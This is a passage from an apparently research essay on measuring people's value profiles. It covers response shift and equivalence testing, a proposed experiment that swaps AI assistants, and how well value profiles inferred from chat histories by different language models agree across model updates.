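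The questionnaire and the choices correlated at only 0.41. Huang and colleagues describe this as a gap between the values people declare and those they act on. However, the figure appears to compare the group's average profiles on the two measures, so it doesn't show how well any one person's two profiles matched. With only ten values to correlate, it is also compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.8.

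The choices were noisy. Five dilemmas appeared twice in the same questionnaire with the options in a different order, and people repeated their answer 69% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Each value was an option in about 43 dilemmas, so much of this noise averages out. Even so, a person who chose at random could easily pick a given value in anywhere from 12% to 38% of the dilemmas that offered it.

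The choices may also have measured something other than values. A parent might suggest a calm talk with her former partner because it is likely to work, whichever value the researchers attached to that option. The average choices of the human participants and of ten language models correlated at 0.99, as one would expect if some of the actions were more sensible than others.

An assistant that asked Mara to resolve dilemmas would therefore probably record a different profile from one that showed her the portraits, even on the same afternoon.

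### When the meaning of an answer changes

A measure can also change while its wording stays the same. In 1976, Robert Golembiewski and two colleagues, who studied organisational change, distinguished three kinds of change in people's answers. Suppose a portrait describes someone who thinks it is important to be successful, and Mara's rating of it rises from 4 to 5 after she talks to an assistant.

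Suppose a woman rates a description of someone who values success as "like me" after talking with an AI assistant, having chosen a lower rating before. In alpha change, success now matters more to her. In beta change, she uses the scale differently. Before the conversation she compared herself with her very ambitious sister, so "like me" seemed too strong. The assistant then described how most people feel about their careers, and she seems quite driven compared with them. In gamma change, she understands success differently. She now counts raising happy children as success, so her two ratings are about different things. According to *The Measurement and Control of Beta Change*, researchers can claim alpha change only after ruling out the other two.

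Health researchers have developed a similar account. Patients sometimes report a good quality of life although their health has got worse, and one explanation is that they now judge quality of life differently. Mirjam Sprangers and Carolyn Schwartz (not the Schwartz of the value theory) called this response shift. They defined it as a change in the meaning of a person's self-evaluation, and it has three possible sources (Sébille, Lix and colleagues, 2021, *Critical examination of current response shift methods*). Recalibration is a change in the person's internal standards, as in beta change. Reconceptualization is a change in how they define what they are judging, as in gamma change. Reprioritization is a change in their values.

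Reprioritization causes a problem when researchers use this account to study values. If a patient who can no longer run now cares more about her family than about fitness, a health researcher may need to correct for that change before comparing the patient's quality of life over time. But a value questionnaire is meant to detect such changes, so a researcher who treated all reprioritization as a fault in the measure would remove what she was looking for.

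The idea is still useful within a single value. Suppose one portrait for caring benevolence is about helping relatives and another about helping friends. If friends become more central to what caring means to people, the second portrait becomes a better measure of their benevolence.

| What changed | Golembiewski's term | Sprangers and Schwartz's term | What changes in the measurement model |
|---|---|---|---|
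| Success matters more | Alpha change | None (real change in what is measured) | Average of the underlying value |
| People use the scale differently | Beta change | Recalibration | Intercept of a portrait |
| One portrait says more about the value than before | No separate term | Reprioritization | Size of its loading |
| A portrait now refers to something else | Gamma change | Reconceptualization | Which value it loads on |

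Sébille and colleagues examined 11 methods for detecting response shift and concluded that none rules out other explanations. In one of them, the then-test, people answer again after an intervention and also re-rate how they were before it. Suppose Mara's average achievement rating is 4.0 before the conversation and 5.0 after it, and she then re-rates her earlier level as 4.6. The then-test would count 0.6 of the rise as recalibration and 0.4 as real change.

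This assumes Mara remembers accurately. In the writing experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, people's recollections of their earlier opinions leaned towards the assistant's side. If Mara's recollection leaned the same way, the 0.6 would be a memory error, and the then-test would understate the assistant's influence by more than half.

Researchers can also ask people to rate the same fictional cases on both occasions. For example, Mara could rate how important success is to Tom, who works every weekend in the hope of promotion. Tom's description is the same both times, so a different rating would suggest that she now uses the scale differently.

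### Testing equivalence over time

The most widely used statistical approach is to compare two occasions with the equivalence tests used for groups. *Using structural equation modeling to investigate change and response shift* (Verdam, Oort and Sprangers, 2021) describes a version in which the researcher looks for loadings and intercepts that differ between the occasions, then compares the averages of the underlying value while allowing for those differences.

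Suppose the three achievement portraits each have a loading of 1, and their average ratings rise by 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3 after a conversation. The ordinary score, which is the mean of the three, rises by 0.5. The model would normally attribute 0.3 of this to a real rise in achievement and the other 0.2 to a 0.6 rise in the first portrait's intercept.

Searching for the items responsible for a difference can produce false positives. *Response shift after coronary revascularization*, a study of heart patients, freed the loadings and intercepts one at a time and tested whether each change significantly improved the fit. The PVQ-RR has at least 57 loadings and 57 intercepts, so testing each at the 5% level would flag about six by chance even if none had shifted. The researcher would have to correct for the number of tests.

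Like the tests for groups, this test does not detect a shift that affects all the items for a value in the same way. Mara now compares herself with less ambitious people, and this could cause such a shift because she would probably make the same comparison for every portrait about success.

It also misses shifts that go up for some people and down for others. These shifts affect only an item's error variance, which Verdam and colleagues leave out of their main steps because it doesn't matter for average change.

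The test can detect a shift but doesn't identify its cause, which a control group can help determine. *Re-evaluating randomized clinical trials of psychological interventions* fitted the model separately to the treatment and control groups of trials that measured insomnia, depression and personal meaning. If an intercept moves by the same amount in both groups, the likely cause is something they share, such as answering the questionnaire a second time. If it moves only in the treatment group, the treatment is the better explanation.

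### An experiment that swaps the assistants

An experiment to separate noise, changed values and a changed measure could start with all participants completing the PVQ-RR on a form without AI. The researchers would then randomly assign them to five groups for two more sessions, two weeks apart.

| Group | First session | Second session |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Assistant A | Assistant A |
| 2 | Assistant B | Assistant B |
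| 3 | Assistant A | Assistant B |
| 4 | Assistant B | Assistant A |
| 5 | Plain form | Plain form |

A month later, everyone would complete the plain form again.

Groups 1 and 2 show how much people's scores vary when the assistant stays the same. Groups 3 and 4 show how much they vary when it changes, and using both orders separates the effect of switching from the effect of answering again. If the changes in people's achievement scores had a standard deviation of 0.58 with the same assistant and 0.70 with a new one, switching would add variation with a standard deviation of √(0.70² − 0.58²), or about 0.39 points. Switching would typically move individual scores up or down by that much, even if the average stayed the same. Neither *DeliberationBench* nor Rahman and colleagues' study could measure this added variation.

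By a rough calculation, the study would need about 220 people who switch and 220 who don't for an 80% chance of detecting such a difference in variation. Anything the first assistant changed may still affect the second session, so the researchers should also compare A and B using the first session alone.

The plain form at the start and group 5 are included to detect an influence that both assistants share, because comparing A with B would not reveal it.

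To find out whether the measure has changed, the researchers need anchor items, which work the same way under both assistants. For each value, both assistants could show two of the three portraits word for word and refuse to explain them, but could explain the third. If people with similar ratings on the anchors rate the third portrait higher under B, B's explanation has probably changed what that portrait measures. If ratings of the anchors rise too, either people's values have changed or the conversation has changed how they use the scale. Ratings of fictional people like Tom would help show which.

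If the shift still appears on the final plain form a month later and the ratings of Tom haven't moved, a change in values is the best explanation. If the shift has gone, the assistant may have changed people's priorities briefly, or only changed how they answered. The ratings of Tom from the original session would help show which.

The researchers would also have to set an equivalence margin in advance. If the margin for the average score on one value is 0.15 points and the true difference is zero, the 220 people who switch would be enough for an 80% chance of showing equivalence. An AI system adapted to one person needs a margin for individuals as well. For example, the researchers could require that switching add less than five percentage points to the share of people whose top value changes. If a fifth of people change their top value even with the same assistant, showing this would take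 about 800 people who switch and 800 who don't.

People might also remember their earlier answers and repeat them, which would make every group look more stable than it is. Shuffling the portraits, as Boerstler and colleagues did with their patients, would help a little. The researchers would also have to fix the model version behind each assistant for the whole study, so that nobody in groups 1 and 2 switches assistants without anyone noticing.

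## Does a profile inferred by AI survive a change of model?

An AI system can infer Mara's value profile without asking her any questions, by scoring messages she has already sent. If a researcher scores the same messages with an old model and a new one and gets two different profiles, the difference can't come from her values or her words. The comparison is also easy to run, because nobody has to answer questions twice.

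### From messages to scores

Koo, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Value Faces*, describe a system that builds profiles from people's chat histories with friends, relatives and colleagues. It splits each history wherever two messages are more than two hours apart. A language model, Gemma 3 27B, then rates how strongly the person expresses each of Schwartz's ten original values in each conversation, from 1 (acts against it) to 5. It also gives two scores from 0 to 100, one for how revealing the conversation is and one for how much evidence it contains about each value. The profile is a weighted average of the ratings:

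weight = (0.2 + 0.8 × how revealing ÷ 100) × evidence ÷ 100

Suppose Mara has two conversations that bear on achievement. In one she talks at length about a promotion, and the model rates achievement at 5, with scores of 80 for how revealing the conversation is and 90 for evidence. In the other she jokes about skipping a course, and the model gives a rating of 2, with scores of 20 and 30. The conversations get weights of 0.76 and 0.11, so her achievement score, the weighted average of the two ratings, is 4.6. If a new model kept everything else the same but scored the evidence in the joke at 90, her achievement score would fall to 4.1. Two models can therefore give the same ratings and still produce different profiles.

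The model also has to decide which remarks are evidence for which value. ConvScale asked about one questionnaire item at a time, so each answer could be matched to an item, but remarks in ordinary chat aren't tied to items. In *AI and My Values*, where an AI predicted people's PVQ-RR answers from a month of chat, one participant had rated a portrait about being wealthy 5 out of 6 for how much it was like him. The AI predicted 2, partly because he had mentioned a cheap kebab, a connection he called "super forced".

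### Values that never come up

A scoring model also needs a rule for values that a person doesn't mention. Koo and colleagues instructed theirs to answer "no data" and to reserve the lowest rating for people who reject a value. In early tests on the researchers' own chats, Gemma often didn't make this distinction. It gave the lowest rating in 38% of the cases it rated, compared with 3.4% for GPT-5.2 on the same conversations. In more than two-thirds of the cases where Gemma gave the lowest rating, GPT-5.2 answered "no data".

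The rule can determine where a value falls in the profile. Suppose Mara speaks warmly about her religion in one of six conversations and never mentions it in the others. If the model returns "no data" for the other five, her tradition score is 5. If it scores each of them 1, a plain average is 1.7. Weighting by evidence helps, but the score is still only 3.6 if the conversation about religion gets an evidence weight of 90 and the others get 10 each.

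More explicit instructions cut the number of lowest ratings Gemma gave from 767 to 359. The model and the conversations were the same, so changing the prompt can alter the measure too. Koo and colleagues don't regard all the remaining differences as mistakes. For example, Gemma might treat putting off work as weak evidence against conformity, while GPT-5.2 would give no rating without more evidence.

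Leaving out conversations that give no evidence about a value also has a drawback, because the scores for rarely expressed values then depend on far less text. In the main study, the model rated self-direction in over 94% of conversations but tradition in only 18%.

### How close the predictions come to the questionnaire

Yun and colleagues report that the AI's answers in *AI and My Values* matched the participants' own exactly 30.1% of the time and came within one step 63.6% of the time. The second figure is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because an AI that answered 5 to every portrait would be within one step whenever the person had chosen 4, 5 or 6. It would score 60% for someone who chose those answers on 60% of the portraits.

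The weighted kappa statistic corrects for this, with 0 meaning agreement no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. It was highest for humility, at 0.48. For self-direction in thought it was 0.01, although three-quarters of the predictions for that value were within one step. Most people probably rate independent thinking highly, so the AI could predict nearly everyone's rating closely without telling one person from another.

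Each participant also saw a chart of their questionnaire profile and a chart of the AI's profile, without being told which was which. Fifteen of the 20 thought the questionnaire chart represented them better, and five chose the AI's. With so few people, the true share who would prefer the AI's chart could be from about 9% to 49%. Some of the five had a plausible reason for their choice, such as one who had misread several portraits in the questionnaire and another who thought that Koreans like her tend to pick answers in the middle.

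Participants were less reliable judges of their inferred profiles once they had read the AI's explanations. One had rated the security of his country 5, and the AI gave it 2 because the subject had never come up in his chats. After reading that explanation, he said the AI was right and that he just didn't think about it. He may have been right to reconsider, but the AI had no evidence that he cared little about security. Asking users to check their inferred profiles may therefore fail to catch errors about values they never discussed.

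### Twelve models and the same conversations

Koo and colleagues also had 12 models rate 245 conversations from four of their own chat histories. When two models both rated a value in the same conversation, their ratings differed by an average of 0.84 points on the five-point scale, compared with 1.6 for ratings picked at random. This average excludes cases where only one of the two models found anything to rate. Both models gave a usable rating in only 53,389 of the 161,700 possible comparisons (66 pairs of models, 245 conversations and ten values), or about a third. Even models from the same company differed in how readily they gave ratings. GPT-5.2 gave one in 67% of cases and GPT-5-mini in 45%.

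Differences of less than a point are enough to turn a profile upside down. Suppose two models produce these scores for Mara from the same messages:

| Value | Old model | New model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 4.2 | 3.6 | −0.6 |
| Self-direction | 3.8 | 3.8 | 0 |
| Achievement | 3.4 | 4.2 | +0.8 |

The scores differ by less than half a point on average, yet her top-ranked value is now ranked last. Koo and colleagues compare individual models with GPT-5.2 using cosine similarity, which would be 0.99 for these two profiles. Cosine similarity is close to 1 for almost any two sets of scores in the upper part of a scale, so the 0.97 they report for Gemma doesn't show that Gemma and GPT-5.2 put values in the same order.

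Averaging over all the conversations in a chat history cancels some of the disagreement between models. The resulting profiles had an average rank correlation of 0.81 between models. At that level, a value in a ranking of ten typically moves nearly two places from one model to the other. The correlation was lowest, at 0.69, for the history with the fewest conversations (24).

Even 0.81 may overstate how well the models agree about individuals. If nearly everyone's chats with friends show a lot of self-direction and little tradition, two models could agree on that order while disagreeing about what sets one person apart from another. It would be useful to check whether Mara's profile under the new model is closer to her own old profile than to other people's.

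How the system splits conversations mattered less. When the team changed the two-hour limit to values between half an hour and 12 hours, the new profiles had rank correlations of at least 0.96 with the originals. But most conversations stayed the same whichever limit the team used, so this is an easier test than replacing the model.

### Profiles that differ by relationship

A change in the inferred profile may also reflect whom Mara has been talking to. In the main study, 18 people supplied 79 chat histories. Using only the value ratings, a simple classifier identified which history a new conversation came from 37% of the time, compared with 23% for guessing. Participants had also said beforehand in which of two relationships they showed more of a given value. When they chose one, their answer matched the system's 71% of the time, although the questions covered only the largest differences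 the system had found.

One participant led one student project and was an ordinary member of another. His messages put more emphasis on power and less on benevolence in the project he led. Koo and colleagues call the values a person expresses in one relationship "demonstrated values". They consider no relationship more authentic than another, and they don't treat either profile as a distorted version of a general one.

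If a company scores a person's chats with friends in March and her work messages in June, her profile may change even with the same model. To isolate the effect of a new model, researchers have to give the old and new models the same text.

### Models and expert readers

Agreement between models doesn't show that any of them is right. *Can LLMs Capture Expert Uncertainty?* (Kostina, Dikaiakos and colleagues, 2026) compared four open models with six experts. The experts had read 12 two-hour interviews with people in China, translated into English. The task was to name each interviewee's three most prominent values out of Schwartz's ten.

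The experts agreed only modestly with one another, scoring 0.39 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The best model, Qwen3, named about 1.7 of the three values that most experts chose, compared with 0.9 for random picks. The models were worse at putting the three in order.

All four models chose security much more often than the experts did. Kostina and colleagues leave open whether this is a bias or something the experts overlooked. The interviews asked about people's anxieties and their families' problems, which may have led the models to choose security. But a model biased towards security would overstate it across profiles, and adding more interviews wouldn't average out the error.

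A model that answers consistently can also be wrong. Llama's choices varied less across eight combinations of prompt and text length than choices varied among the experts, which Kostina and colleagues take as a sign of overconfidence. Low variation across prompts shows that a model interprets an interview consistently, but an interview on which six experts disagree may not have a single correct reading.

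### Which values the models mix up

*Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 20 models could name the value expressed in each of 1,000 short Russian texts, 100 for each of ten values. The models named the expected value first 68% of the time and placed it among their top three 89% of the time. They only had to label texts, so the study didn't produce profiles of people.

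Two other AI models had supplied the expected answers, and the researchers kept only texts on which these two agreed. Two people then labelled each text independently. At least one person confirmed the expected answer for 95% of the texts, but both confirmed it for only 61%. Some of the errors may therefore be reasonable alternative readings, though the same patterns appeared in the texts where both people confirmed the answer.

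About half of the errors were between neighbours on Schwartz's circle, twice as many as expected from how often the models used each label. Many ran mostly in one direction:

| Value in the text | Value the models named | How often | In the other direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism | Benevolence | 29.5% | 2.9% |
| Conformity | Security | 16.5% | 1.9% |
| Tradition | Conformity | 13.7% | 2.3% |
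| Stimulation | Hedonism | 18.2% | 14.5% |

When a model confuses stimulation and hedonism in both directions, the errors partly cancel over a long record, but errors that run only one way accumulate. If Mara often writes about equal rights for strangers, a model that labels this as kindness will make her look devoted to people close to her. The second row may also help explain why the models in the interview study found so much security, if they treated following rules as a way of avoiding danger.

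Combining values into the four higher-order groups removes only some of the labelling errors. Confusing universalism with benevolence doesn't affect the group totals, since both belong to self-transcendence, but other errors move labels from one group to another. Across all 20 models, the share of labels fell by three percentage points for conservation and nearly two for self-transcendence, and rose by about five for openness to change.

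The size of each error depended heavily on the model. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B labelled 80% of the universalism texts as benevolence, while most of the common errors were fairly small for Gemma 4 26B, the most accurate model. Staying with one developer may not help much. Chetvergov and colleagues found that error patterns were hardly more alike within model families than between them.

### Splitting up the variation

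Generalizability theory offers a way to work out how much of a score comes from the person and how much from the model. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) uses it to compare human and AI markers of a Chinese language exam. Ordinary reliability puts all error into a single term. Generalizability theory divides the variation in scores among its sources:

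score = overall average + person + model + occasion + interactions + remaining error

An interaction means that the effect of one source depends on another. Here are three people's achievement scores under an old model and two possible replacements, both of which raise the average by 0.5:

| | Old model | New model, constant bias | New model, interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 3.0 | 3.5 | 4.1 |
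| Ben | 3.4 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Mara | 3.8 | 4.3 | 3.7 |

A constant bias leaves the ranking unchanged, and subtracting 0.5 recovers the old scores exactly. In the example with a person-by-model interaction, the ranking reverses, so subtracting 0.5 gives 3.6, 3.4 and 3.2, which restores the average but leaves Mara last instead of first. A model could cause this reversal if it overrated achievement in people who joke about their work and underrated it in people who discuss it seriously.

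Even a constant bias can reorder the values within a profile if it affects some values more than others. Researchers studying profiles therefore have to include the value as another source of variation and estimate how much the model's bias differs between values. Chetvergov and colleagues tested for this interaction between model and value and found it. Differences in overall accuracy between models and in overall difficulty between values couldn't explain the errors.

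Once researchers have estimated the parts, they can predict how reliable other designs would be. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), which concerns the brands that chatbots recommend, does this to decide whether an audit needs more models or more repetitions. For value scores, the formula would be:

reliability = P ÷ (P + PM ÷ models + PO ÷ occasions + E ÷ (models × occasions))

Suppose the variance between people (P) is 0.50, the person-by-model interaction (PM) is 0.15, the person-by-occasion interaction (PO) is 0.10 and the remaining error (E) is 0.15.

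| Design | Reliability |
|---|---|
| One model, one occasion | 0.56 |
| One model, four occasions | 0.70 |
| One model, unlimited occasions | 0.77 |
| Three models, four occasions | 0.85 |

More text from Mara can't raise the reliability above 0.77, because a single model misjudges her in the same way each time. A researcher who has only used that model won't notice, because its consistent errors about each person look like real differences between people. With text from four occasions, its profiles would appear to have a reliability of 0.91, but they would correlate at only 0.70 with another model's scores on fresh text.

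These figures are for relative reliability, which measures how consistently people are ranked. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) distinguishes this from absolute reliability, which also counts as error a model's overall tendency to score people too high or too low. If that bias has a variance of 0.10, the second design has an absolute reliability of 0.62, compared with a relative reliability of 0.70. Absolute reliability is the relevant figure for an AI product that acts whenever a score exceeds 4.

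Koo and colleagues compared 12 models on only four chat histories. That is far too few to estimate how the differences between models vary from person to person, so the comparison can't provide the variances needed for a real calculation.

### Testing the scoring model

Ikram and Haig (2026) give the most detailed plan for testing a machine scorer, though their subject is not value profiles. In *Is the Platform Part of the Measurement?*, they ask whether software that labels comments about British economic policy as positive, neutral or negative works the same way on Twitter, Reddit, YouTube and Quora. A researcher could use the same plan to compare model versions instead of platforms.

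The researchers make decisions such as which events to use for comparing platforms before anyone sees the results. People label a sample of comments without seeing the machine's labels, and the researchers estimate the machine's error separately for each platform. They also repeat the sentiment analysis with a second classifier trained on different data, and attribute a problem to the platform only if both classifiers show it.

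Ikram and Haig haven't yet carried out the full plan, and their main result is a simulation. They gave four platforms the same true opinion but different ways of turning it into labels. Over 500 runs, an index that pooled the labels had the wrong sign on an average of 13.8 days out of 60, compared with 0.8 days for an index that corrected for each platform. The correction used the platforms' true settings, which nobody would know in practice. The researchers also chose those settings to illustrate the problem, so the results don't estimate how large the errors in value profiles are.

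Ikram and Haig also describe a real case in which two classifiers scored the same 255,446 comments. The classifiers gave the same label to 88% of the comments and ranked the policy topics in nearly the same order, but their shares of positive and negative comments differed. Both had been trained on labels produced by the same word list. The main classifier labelled more comments positive than negative or neutral on every policy topic, even though the period included a cost-of-living crisis. Ikram and Haig consider this implausible and suspect that the word list caused it. Two models that give Mara matching profiles may likewise have learned the same mistake.

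### Keeping scores comparable after an update

The simplest precaution is to keep using the same model. Koo and colleagues run their own copy of Gemma, so no provider can replace it without their knowledge, and they turn off its randomness. A researcher who relies on a company's hosted model can keep using it only until the company withdraws it. The prompt has to stay fixed too. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) found that rewording a prompt without changing its meaning can change the labels, especially on tasks that call for interpretation. A fixed model also keeps its biases, and it may interpret people less accurately as slang and topics change.

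When an update is unavoidable, a researcher can run a stored set of conversations through the old and new models. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) notes that biases vary between versions of a model as well as between families, so this comparison is worth running even for a minor update. If the stored set also includes the same people's PVQ-RR answers, the researcher can see both how far the models differ and which comes closer to those answers. The set has to resemble the text that the model will score, because chats between friends may not show how a new model treats work messages.

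Rescoring the whole archive with the new model is better still, since every profile then comes from the same scorer. But this requires keeping people's private messages. Koo and colleagues delete all message text after scoring to protect their participants, so they could never rescore the main study with a better model. A company that does the same would need another way to link its old profiles to its new ones.

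A company can use a bridging sample to convert scores from one model to the other. While both models are available, it asks some current users for permission to score their messages with each, and bases the conversion on the results. This is a stronger design than the one Ikram and Haig have to use, in which different people comment on the same event on different platforms. Because both models score the same text, the company doesn't have to assume that two groups of people hold the same opinions.

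If the difference between the two models' scores has a standard deviation of 0.5 points, 100 people are enough to estimate the average shift on one value with a standard error of 0.05. The standard error grows with successive updates, to about 0.15 after nine conversions in a row, so it helps to keep one set of volunteers' messages permanently and compare every new model directly with the first. Bridging can correct a bias that everyone shares, but as the table of three people showed, a conversion based on averages can't restore people's original ranking if the new model changed it by shifting their scores by different amounts.

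Combining several models reduces the interaction. If a company averages the scores from four models and replaces one with a model that scores Mara's achievement 0.5 points higher, her average rises by only 0.125. In the interview study, combining three models improved the match with the experts' top three values by 8 to 10 percentage points over the average single model, though Kostina and colleagues don't compare the combinations with the best single model. Averaging can't remove an error that all the models share. All four models in the study found more concern for security than the experts did, so a combination of them could give Mara nearly the same profile after every update and overstate her concern for security each time.
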